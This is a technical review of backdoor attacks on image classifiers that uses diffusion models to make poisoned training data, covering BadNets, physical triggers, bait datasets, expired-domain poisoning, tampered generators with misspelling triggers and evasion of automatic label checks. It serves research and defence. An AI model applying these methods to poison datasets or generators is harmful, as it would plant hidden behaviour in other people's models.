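# Making backdoor training data with generative models: image editing and text-to-image generation under different attacker access

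## Backdoors, trigger objects and diffusion models

A backdoor is a behaviour that an image model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a pattern of pixels or a real object. The model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures, so its owner has little reason to suspect it, but when the trigger is present it gives an output that an attacker chose. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the data on which somebody else will train a model. For some years attackers and researchers made these examples by hand, stamping patterns on pictures or photographing objects. Since about 2023 researchers have also made them with diffusion models, which are image generators such as Stable Diffusion. They either edit an object into existing pictures or generate whole pictures from a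 text description.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started this line of work with *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and then checks the result on ordinary test pictures. In their first experiment, they copied some handwritten digits from a training set, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label. The trained network gave at least 99.91 percent of marked digits the label the attacker intended, and its error on unmarked digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

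They then tested the attack on American road signs, pasting a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower onto pictures of stop signs and relabelling those signs as speed limits. The three resulting networks classified 90 to 94 percent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, the flower network matched the network trained on clean data, at about 90 percent average accuracy. The bomb network's accuracy was about three points lower, a drop that a customer with strict accuracy requirements might have noticed.

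### Definition and measures

Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the whole training process. Most later work assumes a weaker attacker who can change only the data, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, give a compact notation for that case. The training set D holds n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an image and its label. The attacker picks a subset P of the numbers 1 to n. For every i in P, a trigger function T puts the trigger into the image, and the attacker changes the label to the target class t, so that (xᵢ, yᵢ) becomes (T(xᵢ), t). All other pairs stay as they were. The poisoning ratio is

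r = |P| / n

The victim then trains a classifier f on the mixture as usual. Training pushes f to fit both the clean and the poisoned pairs, which a network can do by learning the ordinary classes along with an exception to predict t whenever the trigger is present.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, and the attacker poisons 5 percent of it, or 50 pictures. The attacker adds a ball to 50 cat pictures and changes their labels to "dog". The victim's network then trains on 450 ordinary cat pictures, 500 dog pictures, and 50 pictures of cats with a ball, labeled "dog".

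Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. If the victim tries 200 new pictures with no ball in them and the model gets 190 right, clean accuracy is 95 percent. Attack success rate is the share of test pictures with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. If the attacker shows the model 100 new cats with a ball and it answers "dog" for 90, the attack success rate is 90 percent. In symbols:

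clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

The condition at the end of the second line comes from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, because a model without a backdoor would also label a dog with a ball "dog". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), writes the formula without the condition. The choice matters in the cat and dog example. On a test set of half cats and half dogs, all with a ball, a classifier with no backdoor that makes no mistakes would score 50 percent without the condition. With a thousand classes, the condition makes almost no difference.

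Papers also calculate the poisoning ratio differently. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) add m poisoned pictures to n clean ones and report m / (n + m). Adding 50 poisoned pictures to the 1,000 above, instead of altering 50 of them, gives a ratio of 4.8 percent.

A backdoor that works on edited test pictures may still fail on real photographs. In *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets*, Yang, La and colleagues (2023) therefore report accuracy and success rate on the digital test set, as well as real-photo accuracy and real-photo success rate on photographs they took themselves.

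### Dirty and clean labels

The cats labelled "dog" are dirty-label poison because their labels contradict the pictures. This makes the backdoor easy to learn, since only the ball supports the label. It also makes the poison easier to find, as *Checkerboard* (2026) notes, because anyone who looks at the picture can see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues tried a crude search for such mismatches. They hid 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted the classifier's prediction. They found about 20 of the poisoned pictures among the 300 worst-fitting ones, and finding one is enough to alert a careful curator.

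In clean-label poison, the label matches the picture. In the running example, the attacker would put the ball into pictures of dogs and keep the label "dog". This simple version hardly works. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets method to correctly labelled pictures, only one class passed 50 percent attack success, even with a quarter of the pictures in the target class poisoned. The network can already recognise the dog, so it learns little from the ball. Turner and colleagues therefore made the animal harder to recognise, either by using a generative model to blend the picture slightly towards another class or by adding small disturbances that confuse a classifier, so that the trigger became easier to learn than the animal.

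Later clean-label attacks need very little poisoned data. *Narcissus* (2022) backdoors a model by poisoning 0.05 percent of the training set, and the attacker needs to know only examples from the target class. Most work with trigger objects still uses dirty labels.

### From pixel patterns to objects

A pixel pattern is easy to learn because it looks the same and sits in the same place in every poisoned picture, but the backdoor then comes to depend on that appearance and position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small pictures with a grey and black square, three pixels wide, in one corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, attack success fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent. Mirroring the whole picture reduced it to about 1 percent. Randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned pictures during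 training fixed this, and the backdoor then also survived printing and photographing. But this method transforms the poisoned pictures anew throughout training, which an attacker who only supplies a dataset cannot easily arrange.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on pictures of dogs. A BadNets patch succeeded on 99.57 percent of digital test pictures but on none of the photographs they took of printed copies. The sample of photographs was small (the percentages are consistent with a set of 42), but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

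To use a pixel pattern against a deployed system, the attacker also needs access to the image after the camera takes it and before the classifier reads it. For a car or a door camera, that means breaking into the image pipeline in real time. A physical trigger is a real object that activates the backdoor when it appears in a photograph. It removes the need for this access because the attacker can simply put on a pair of sunglasses or leave a ball on the floor. In 2017, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This was only a hint that physical triggers could work, since they used a single sign and the yellow paper square looks much like the yellow digital square in the training pictures.

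*FIGhost* (2025), a paper on traffic signs, points out that a trigger object left in a scene affects every system that sees it, so the attacker has little control over when the backdoor fires. For researchers, getting any pictures that contained trigger objects was the larger obstacle.

To build a dataset of trigger objects, Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. An ethics board approved the study, and every volunteer signed a consent form. The dataset has 3,205 photographs, 535 of them clean and 2,670 with a trigger. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the seven objects reached at least 98 percent attack success on one common face-recognition network, while the earrings reached 69 percent. The team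 traced the earrings' lower success to their position, because the network relies on the middle of the face. Sunglasses and a bandana also became less effective when the team moved them away from that area.

A dataset of ten faces is small. ImageNet, a standard collection for training classifiers, has about 1.3 million pictures, and Yang and colleagues calculate that poisoning 5 percent of it would take 65,000 pictures containing the trigger object. That is about 24 times the number of trigger photographs Wenger's team took.

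In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) made poisoned data without taking new photographs. They searched public collections for images in which two objects already appear together, such as a pencil on a desk, and relabelled them so that one object became the trigger. This takes little labour, but the attacker can use only objects that appear often enough beside the right classes.

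In the face study, Wenger's team digitally pasted sunglasses and bandanas onto clean photographs, trained a network on the edited images, and tested it on people wearing real ones. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted ones. If pasted pictures of an object can replace photographs of the real object in training, then a good enough image generator can also produce the poisoned data.

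### How diffusion models make pictures

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates new ones by starting from pure noise. Much later work builds on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which has a fixed process that turns images into noise and a learned process that reverses it.

The fixed half takes a training picture x₀ and adds a little random noise to it, again and again, for 1,000 steps in their experiments, until hardly anything of the picture remains. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because a formula gives the noisy picture at any step t directly:

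xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise and ᾱₜ sets how much of the picture is left. ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last.

For the learned half, the trainer draws a picture, a step t and some noise ε at random, combines them by the formula, and feeds the result xₜ and the step number to a neural network, which predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction ε̂(xₜ, t) and the true ε over many such draws. Generating a new picture starts from pure noise and uses no training picture as input. At each step, down to the first, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes a small part of that noise and adds back a little fresh noise.

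Conditioning controls what the picture will show by giving the network another input, c, so that it learns to predict noise for the kind of picture c specifies. This input can be a class label. In a text-to-image model, it is a text embedding, a list of numbers that another network computes from a written description. Training pairs pictures with their descriptions, so the network learns how the right noise prediction depends on the words.

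Conditioning alone often follows the description only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the remedy that became standard. An earlier method had used a separate classifier, trained on noisy pictures, to push each step towards the wanted class. Ho and Salimans dropped the classifier. During training they blank out the condition at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it (written ∅). At every step of making a picture they ask for both predictions and combine them:

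ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(xₜ, c) − w · ε̂(xₜ, ∅)

The difference between the two predictions is the description's contribution, and the weight w amplifies it. If the network predicts 0.5 for a pixel with the description and 0.3 without it, then w = 2 gives 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. With w = 0, the result is the ordinary conditional prediction. Many papers, including *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), write the same rule with a scale s = 1 + w, so a scale of 1 in one paper can be equivalent to a weight of 0 in another.

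In tests by Ho and Salimans, strengthening the guidance by raising w improved individual pictures but reduced the variety among them. *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method. The trade-off also matters for poisoning, because the attacker wants the trigger object to appear clearly every time but also wants enough variety for a classifier to recognise it in new scenes. Attackers can also guide the denoising steps with signals other than words, and some attacks use a poisoning loss, a score of how well a picture would work as poison.

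Text-guided image editing takes an existing image and a written instruction, so it suits an attacker with dataset access, who has both the images and their labels. Text-to-image generation needs only a written description, so label-only access, meaning knowledge of the class names, is enough.

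## What the attacker has: images and labels, labels only, or the generator

Yang and colleagues treat dataset access and label-only access as the two extreme starting points for making a physical backdoor dataset. They wrote mainly for researchers who need such datasets to study, but an attacker would have the same two starting points. The cases differ in what the attacker knows, how much of the training data the attacker controls, and how the poison reaches a victim.

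### Dataset access

Yang and colleagues consider dataset access realistic because most large datasets are public, such as ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of plants and animals. The attacker edits the trigger object into some of the pictures and relabels them. Editing suits this situation because only the added object is synthetic, so the poisoned pictures look much like the clean ones.

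Yang and colleagues do not say how the edited dataset would reach a victim. The simplest way would be to publish the altered copy on a dataset-sharing site. But anyone who has the original can compare the two file by file and find every edited picture, so the attack would work only on victims who download from a secondary source and never check their copy against the original.

Some datasets are easier to alter because their curators publish only the web addresses of the images, and each user downloads the images from the sites that host them. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) estimates that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of each dataset it examined. The researchers bought some of these domains, monitored the requests for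 six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This method affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. A share of 0.01 percent is also small compared with the 5 percent or more of the data that Yang and colleagues poison in their editing experiments. An attacker who relied on expired domains would need a bigger budget or an attack that works with far less poison.

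### Label-only access

In Yang and colleagues' label-only scenario, an attacker generates a whole dataset from a list of class names and publishes it as "bait", hoping that people will train on it. Their example is medicine, where researchers have few datasets to choose from because patient data are confidential and hard to collect.

The publisher of a bait dataset knows less than an attacker with dataset access but has more control, because the publisher supplies every image and label and can choose any poisoning ratio, how prominent the trigger is, and which classes it appears with. A suspicious user also has no original images to compare with the published ones. But people have to find the dataset and trust it, whereas a copy of ImageNet has a familiar name. The publisher also cannot stop users from mixing in their own data, which lowers the poisoning ratio.

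### How well the division holds

An attacker with only the labels can generate pictures from them but cannot use editing, at least at first, while an attacker with the full dataset can use both methods. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also mix real, edited and generated pictures. Generating pictures may be worthwhile even when real ones are available. In Yang and colleagues' tests, generated pictures scored higher than edited ones on an automatic measure of human preference, which they take as a sign that people would find the generated ones less suspicious.

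An attacker who has only the labels can still use image editing. For the label "dog", the attacker can generate a picture of a dog or find a photograph of one online, then edit a ball into it. Neither picture would come from the victim's dataset, but the editing model only needs one that matches the label.

Labels-only access is therefore a real limit only where pictures of the class are rare, as in some areas of medicine. A general text-to-image model was probably trained on few such pictures too, so its output may be least convincing there. The experiments by Yang and colleagues do not settle this, because they used five classes whose pictures are easy to find on the internet: dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs. Their label-only results still test how far an attacker can get without collecting any images, but they give little evidence about whether a bait dataset of medical scans would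 fool a radiologist.

### An attacker with examples of one class

The attacker in *Narcissus* has examples of the target class only and may not know what the other classes are. This falls between dataset access and label-only access. The attacker is one of many suppliers from whom the victim gathers data. In face recognition, a typical case, users send in photographs of themselves, so a malicious user can alter their own photographs but not anyone else's.

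The attacker also knows the general task, because organisations often announce it when they ask for data. An attacker who knows that the task is face recognition can collect other faces from the internet to practise on. The researchers took these extra pictures from datasets that shared no classes with the victim's data, so that the attacker would learn nothing about that data from them.

Earlier clean-label attacks required the attacker to know much more. Turner and colleagues' method requires pictures from all classes, either to blend classes or to train the classifier it aims to confuse. Sleeper Agent changes correctly labelled pictures so that they affect training as mislabelled pictures with a trigger would. To calculate the changes, the attacker needs a model trained on the entire training set.

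*Narcissus* gets around this by calculating a trigger pattern that already tends to push a classifier towards the target class, so a few examples are enough. Earlier attacks used an arbitrary trigger, such as a coloured square, and the victim's model needed many examples to connect it with the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small pictures, *Narcissus* reached an attack success rate of 85.81 percent by poisoning 0.05 percent of the data. Existing clean-label attacks reached only 1.72 percent with the same amount of poison, even with knowledge of the full training set.

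An attacker can thus succeed with little knowledge or control, but only if they can choose the trigger freely. The researchers got the pattern to work in the physical world by applying it to objects. But the appearance of an everyday object such as a tennis ball is fixed, so an attacker can't optimise it for a target class. Dirty-label poison made by editing or generation remains the more obvious choice for such triggers.

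Generating pictures does not always reduce the need for data. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), the attacker generates correctly labelled pictures guided by a poisoning loss, then refines them with existing attacks such as Sleeper Agent, and so still needs training data.

### An attacker who controls the generator

An attacker can also tamper with a generator that other people use, instead of a dataset. Collecting and labelling photographs is expensive, so many practitioners download a diffusion model and generate some of their training pictures. If the model puts a trigger into some of these pictures, its users unknowingly poison their own data. The attacker needs no access to their datasets or training process.

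*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) warned early on that a compromised diffusion model could damage every application that depends on it. Its attack made the model produce a chosen picture when a trigger appeared in the input. The attack did not target classifiers later trained on the model's output.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, attacked classifiers trained partly on generated pictures. They put a trigger pattern on the pictures of one class, the target, kept the correct labels, and trained a diffusion model on the result. A user who asks this model for the target class by name gets correct pictures of it that also contain the trigger. Pictures of the other classes are clean. The user then mixes the generated pictures with an equal number of real ones and trains a classifier as usual.

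Lu and colleagues tested five trigger patterns on CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small pictures in ten classes. When all the target-class pictures in the generator's training data had the trigger, attack success ranged from 63 to nearly 100 percent. A simple pattern of faint stripes succeeded on 99.6 percent of test pictures, compared with 96.8 percent when the researchers poisoned the classifier's data directly. Finer patterns were less effective through the generator than through direct poisoning, and success with the *Narcissus* trigger fell from 98.8 to 63.3 percent. When only half of the target-class pictures had the trigger, success fell to 76 percent for the stripes and 14 percent for the weakest pattern.

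The classifiers' clean accuracy was about 94 percent in all of these tests, slightly higher than the 93.8 percent of a classifier trained only on real pictures, because the additional generated pictures helped. A user who checked accuracy would conclude that the generator worked properly.

Training a large diffusion model from scratch takes hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, so a real attacker would more likely fine-tune an existing one, which took Lu and colleagues about an hour. When they used simple fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion, with a fine noise pattern as the trigger, the resulting classifier had an attack success rate of 2.5 percent, and the generated pictures were poor enough to raise suspicion. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, which loses fine detail, and the denoising steps then smooth away much of what is left. The trigger also leaked into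 pictures of other classes, which weakened its link with the target class.

Lu and colleagues responded with a smoother pattern that was the same in every picture and a training objective that kept the trigger in the target class and out of the others. This raised attack success to 46.5 percent and restored most of the image quality. When they removed only the part of the objective that protected the other classes, success dropped to 0.2 percent. The stripes again did better than the noise pattern, at 63.7 percent. These success rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers used stronger triggers in the tests than in the fine-tuning data, with the noise pattern two and a half times as strong.

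Users with the least real data are the most likely to depend on a generator, so Lu and colleagues also tested that situation. In one test, each class had five real pictures and 800 generated ones. The generated pictures improved clean accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the backdoor still worked. When the classifier learned the classes from generated pictures alone, attack success reached 64.5 percent. A tampered generator could therefore reach the same data-poor users as a bait dataset would, while helping them with their task.

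### Triggers hidden in ordinary wording

In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) tampered with Stable Diffusion differently, by giving the generator a backdoor of its own. In their attack, Eidolon, certain words in the user's prompt activate this backdoor. The words are either common misspellings of the target class, such as "ct" for "cat", or words that people often use when describing that class and rarely otherwise. When one of them appears, the generator draws a different animal, such as a dog, with a visual trigger on it. The user, who asked for a cat, labels the image "cat". The attacker alters the generator once, and users then produce the dirty-label poison themselves.

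Al Nahian and colleagues trained twelve types of classifier on three datasets. Each classifier received 8 percent of the real training data plus 10,000 or 20,000 generated pictures, about 5 percent of them poisoned. On CIFAR-10, with trigger words chosen from typical descriptions, the average attack success rate over seven classifiers was 98.51 percent. Clean accuracy was two to three points higher than without the generated pictures. The backdoor also spread beyond the nine classes the researchers had attacked. On CIFAR-100, success over all 100 classes ranged from 69 to 91 percent, depending on the classifier.

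A careful user might have another model check 10,000 generated pictures for wrong labels, since few people would look through them all. Al Nahian and colleagues therefore adjusted the visual trigger until such models recognised the target class in the picture. In a test with 180 poisoned pictures, 97 percent passed the automatic check, compared with fewer than 1 percent without the adjustment. When the researchers used a weaker model to adjust the trigger, only 35 percent passed.

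The attack also depends on how often users type the trigger words. Al Nahian and colleagues cite estimates that people make about two and a half to three spelling mistakes per hundred words, but most of these would be in words other than the class name. In the experiments, the researchers inserted the trigger words at a fixed rate and did not observe real users. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time when 2 percent of the descriptions contained a trigger word, and 50 percent of the time when 0.5 percent did. A user whose script inserts correctly spelled class names into a fixed sentence would never trigger the attack. The attack by Lu and colleagues avoids this weakness because the correct class name is enough to trigger it.

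Al Nahian and colleagues got similar results, 97 percent, with a later version of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture, gave 91 percent in a test on one pair of classes, and some of its pictures looked grainy. They also tried a defence that cleans every test picture with a diffusion model before classification. It reduced attack success from 99.8 to 18.7 percent, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 85.6 to 52.6 percent, a loss few users would accept.

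### When the generator learns from poisoned data

Lu and colleagues and Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker can train or alter the generator. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only poison a dataset that somebody else uses to train a generator. They used the BadNets recipe. In one experiment with ten ImageNet classes, they put a pixel trigger on pictures of other things and relabelled these as garbage trucks. The poisoned pictures made up 10 percent of the dataset, and no real picture of a garbage truck had the trigger. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the dataset in the normal way and used it to generate 1,000 pictures of garbage trucks.

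The trigger appeared in 73.4 percent of these pictures. Of all the pictures, 54 percent showed the trigger with something other than a garbage truck, and 19.4 percent showed it with a garbage truck, a combination that did not exist in the training data. Pan and colleagues call the increase trigger amplification.

The right baseline for the 73.4 percent is the share of poisoned pictures under the garbage-truck label, not the overall poisoning ratio of 10 percent, because all the poisoned pictures had that label. With ten classes of about equal size, that share would be roughly half, so the generator increased the share of pictures with the trigger by about half rather than sevenfold. Pan and colleagues make this comparison and find an increase at every poisoning ratio they tested. At high poisoning ratios, stronger guidance increased the amplification.

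A classifier trained on the generated pictures does not necessarily learn a stronger backdoor when more of them contain the trigger. At a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, most of the generated pictures with a trigger showed a garbage truck, so their labels were correct. Turner and colleagues had found that correctly labelled pictures with a simple patch are weak poison. From a ratio of about 5 percent, pictures that did not match their labels became more common, and these are much more effective at creating the backdoor in a classifier.

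Pan and colleagues tested this by training one classifier on the poisoned dataset and another on pictures from the poisoned generator. With one of the triggers and a poisoning ratio of 1 percent, the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time on the first classifier and 0.65 percent on the second. At a ratio of 5 percent, the rates were 99 and 56 percent. Training on generated pictures protected less reliably on a different dataset, Caltech15, where another trigger still succeeded 48 percent of the time at a ratio of 1 percent. It also lowered accuracy by about 2 to 12 percentage points. An attacker who can poison only a little of a generator's training data may therefore achieve nothing. However, Lu and colleagues show that correctly labelled pictures can pass on a backdoor when the trigger is suited to this and appears throughout the target class.

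All these generator experiments used digital patterns as triggers. None of the researchers tested whether a tampered generator could make a classifier react to a real tennis ball or book in front of a camera. The evidence so far for physical triggers comes from attackers who make the pictures themselves.

| What the attacker has | Usable method | Point of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Images and labels of an existing dataset | Editing, generation or both | An altered copy of the dataset, or expired domains that host its images |
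| Examples of the target class only | A calculated pattern on correctly labelled pictures | The attacker's own contribution to a pooled dataset |
| Class names only | Generation, or editing of pictures that the attacker first generates or finds | A bait dataset |
| Control of a generator | Training or fine-tuning the generator to add a trigger | A diffusion model that others download to make training pictures |
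| Some of the data for somebody else's generator | Mislabelled pictures with a trigger | The dataset on which the generator trains |

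## Editing existing images to add a trigger

An attacker with dataset access wants to change one thing in each image, such as adding a ball beside a cat on a lawn while keeping the cat and the lawn the same. Text-to-image models are badly suited to this because nearly identical descriptions, such as "a cat" and "a black cat", can produce completely different cats. An editing model takes the original image as input along with the text, and it learns to leave most of the image unchanged.

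### How an editor follows an instruction

In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained a model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, such as a request to add boats to a lake. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) calls it the first model that learned to edit from human instructions. Many earlier methods needed a description of the finished picture instead.

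Brooks and colleagues modified Stable Diffusion's network to take the source picture as an extra input. The editor compresses the source picture, as Stable Diffusion does with every picture, and then starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network receives the current noisy image, the compressed source picture and the instruction, which replaces the usual description. After the last step, the editor expands the result into a full picture. Every pixel is newly generated, so the lawn looks the same as before only because the network learned in training to reproduce whatever the instruction does not affect.

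Training the editor requires pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, along with the edit instruction. Few such pairs existed, so Brooks and colleagues generated them. They wrote 700 examples by hand, each with a caption, an instruction and a changed caption, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. GPT-3 then generated more than 450,000 further examples. Stable Diffusion generated a picture for each caption, using a method that produces similar pictures from similar captions. For each pair of captions, they generated 100 pairs of pictures and kept at most four. They trained the editor only on synthetic pictures, but it also works on real photographs.

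According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), most newer training sets for adding objects are made by reversing removals. Their makers take a picture that contains the object, remove the object with another model, and use the result as the "before" image and the original as the "after" image. They don't have to mark where a new object should go, but the editor's quality then depends on how clean the removal was. If the removal leaves a shadow behind, for example, the editor may learn to expect one.

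### Separate weights for picture and instruction

Ordinary classifier-free guidance amplifies the effect of one condition. An editor has two, the source picture c_I and the instruction c_T, and Brooks and colleagues gave each its own weight:

ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, ∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε̂(xₜ, c_I, ∅) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε̂(xₜ, c_I, c_T) − ε̂(xₜ, c_I, ∅)]

At every step the network predicts the noise three times, once with neither the source picture nor the instruction, once with the picture alone, and once with both. To make this possible, the researchers blanked out the picture in 5 percent of the training examples, the instruction in another 5 percent, and both in a further 5 percent. The bracket after s_I is the change in the prediction from adding the picture, and the bracket after s_T is the further change from adding the instruction.

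Suppose the three predictions for one pixel are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. With both weights at 1, everything cancels except the last prediction, 0.6. Raising s_T to 3 gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8. Raising s_I to 2 while keeping s_T at 1 gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9.

The formula comes from splitting a probability into three factors. For a picture x,

P(x | c_I, c_T) ∝ P(x) · P(c_I | x) · P(c_T | c_I, x)

The factors measure how plausible the picture is, how well it fits the source, and how well it fits the instruction given the source. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum. Up to sign and scale, a diffusion model's noise prediction estimates the slope of a log probability, so each term of the guidance formula corresponds to one factor. The probability could also be split with the instruction before the source, but Brooks and colleagues found that their order worked better.

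A higher s_T makes the edit stronger, while a higher s_I preserves more of the source picture's layout. The two conflict because adding a ball changes part of the source picture. Setting s_T too low leaves pictures without a ball, and setting it too high may change the cat as well. Brooks and colleagues adjusted the weights for each picture, which is impractical for an attacker editing thousands. Editing took about nine seconds per picture on one graphics processor, so the 65,000 poisoned ImageNet pictures in the calculation by Yang and colleagues would take about a week.

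### Fixing the position with a mask

An instruction leaves the position of the new object largely to the model. Masked inpainting fixes it. The user marks a region of the picture, and the model redraws only that region. In a common version, the sampler overwrites everything outside the region after each denoising step:

xₜ ← m · xₜ + (1 − m) · xₜ(source)

The mask m is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and xₜ(source) is the original picture at the noise level of step t. The model's input includes the surroundings at every step, so the model can match the ball to the light and grass, but it cannot change the cat.

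Strictly separating the masked region from the rest of the image can leave a visible seam. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses masks to put triggers into road scenes. The model changes only the masked region on even steps and works on the whole image on odd steps. This keeps the trigger in place but makes small changes elsewhere.

Masks create extra work because a person or another model has to choose a sensible place for the trigger in every image. *AbracADDbra* (2026), a paper on adding objects, treats placement as a separate task from drawing. An attacker could save effort by using the same region every time, but the backdoor might then depend on that position, as it does with pixel patterns.

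### The VSSC attack

Wang and colleagues applied image editing to physical triggers in 2023. Yang and colleagues credit them with the first framework that uses generative models for backdoors with real objects. A 2024 revision extended the attack from classification to object detection and face verification.

Attackers had moved from conspicuous patches to triggers that people cannot see, such as faint noise or a slight warping of the picture, but blurring, compression or printing easily destroys these. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed VSSC, an attack whose trigger should be visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible. It should be visible so that it survives distortion. Semantic means that the trigger is a recognisable thing, such as a red flower, which an attacker can also obtain in the real world. Sample-specific means that it looks different in every picture, and compatible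 means that it suits the scene, so people don't find it odd.

An image editor draws a new flower for each picture and adapts it to the scene, so the trigger varies without extra effort from the attacker. One dog may get a large flower in sunlight and another a small one in the shade. Real flowers vary in the same ways between photographs. A classifier can memorise the pixels of a fixed patch, but when it sees hundreds of different flowers it has to learn what they have in common, which makes it more likely to recognise a real one.

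Heat maps showing which image areas influenced the classifiers support this explanation. On distorted test images, the VSSC models still responded to the flower, while models trained on two types of fixed patch tended to respond to other parts of the image.

The attacker needs access to the dataset. A language model suggests objects that suit the dataset, an image editor inserts one, and an automatic check rejects failed edits. For classification, Wang and colleagues used Null-text Inversion, an editor that works from descriptions instead of instructions. It finds noise from which Stable Diffusion would regenerate the source picture, then repeats the denoising with a description that includes the trigger object. The attacker gives each accepted picture the label of the target class, so a dog of another breed with a red flower is labelled "Maltese dog". This is the dirty-label method of BadNets,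 except that the editor draws the trigger as an object in the picture.

### Results on dogs and food

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-Dogs (15 breeds, 19,500 training pictures) and FOOD-11 (11 kinds of food, 9,866 training pictures). The triggers were a red flower or a harness for the dogs, and nuts or a strawberry for the food. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 95 percent of edited test pictures for the flower, 89 percent for the harness, 94 percent for the nuts and 87 percent for the strawberry. With 10 percent poisoned, the success rates were between 94 and 99 percent.

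Most of the eight older attacks in the comparison did slightly better than VSSC on this test. BadNets, which uses an unchanging patch, reached 100 percent success on both datasets. But VSSC was more consistent across networks. On a second type of network, with 5 percent of the data poisoned, two of the older attacks succeeded less than 40 percent of the time, while VSSC stayed above 90 percent.

The ranking changed when the team printed edited pictures and photographed the prints with a phone. VSSC succeeded on 97.62 percent of the dog pictures (41 of 42) and 93.33 percent of the food pictures (28 of 30). The team printed only three pictures for each class except the target, so one more or one fewer success would change these rates by two or three points, but VSSC's lead over the older attacks was far larger. In three repeats with another network or more poisoned data, VSSC succeeded on at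 least 90 percent of the prints, while seven of the eight older attacks never exceeded 50 percent.

WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, was the exception, with an attack success rate of 96.67 percent on printed food pictures in one repeat. However, its model classified only 3 percent of the clean prints correctly, because it gave almost every print the target label, with or without a trigger.

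A printed picture still shows the flower that the editor drew, so Wang and colleagues ran a harder test with 100 photographs of real objects for each trigger. They took more than 70 percent of the photographs with a phone and found the rest on social media. With 5 percent of the training data poisoned, attack success was 59 to 68 percent, far lower than on edited pictures. It rose to between 81 and 100 percent when 30 percent of the data was poisoned.

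A poisoning ratio of 30 percent would be hard to hide. In the dog dataset, it would put 5,850 poisoned pictures under a target label that has only 1,300 genuine ones. Even at 5 percent, about two in five pictures labelled as the target breed would show a different breed, and anyone who looked through that class would notice, however natural the flowers looked.

The edited pictures are hard to tell from real ones. Wang and colleagues showed 40 people ten pictures with an added harness and ten in which the dog really wore one, and asked which were poisoned. People were wrong 51.3 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. For five older attacks, error rates ranged from 1 to 35 percent.

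On photographs of real objects, backdoors trained on images edited with Null-text Inversion succeeded more often than those trained on images edited with the older InstructPix2Pix. Both succeeded more often than backdoors trained on pasted patches.

### Object detection and face verification

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Wang and colleagues used a lemon or a beach ball as the trigger in two attacks, one that makes the detector miss the objects and one that makes it misname them. The training data were 17,416 pictures from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object.

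Face verification decides whether two photographs show the same person. Here the trigger was a pair of green glasses or a bandana, and the attacker wanted the system to accept anyone wearing it as one particular person. The researchers poisoned 1 percent of a training set of about 500,000 photographs. They used a different editor for each of these tasks.

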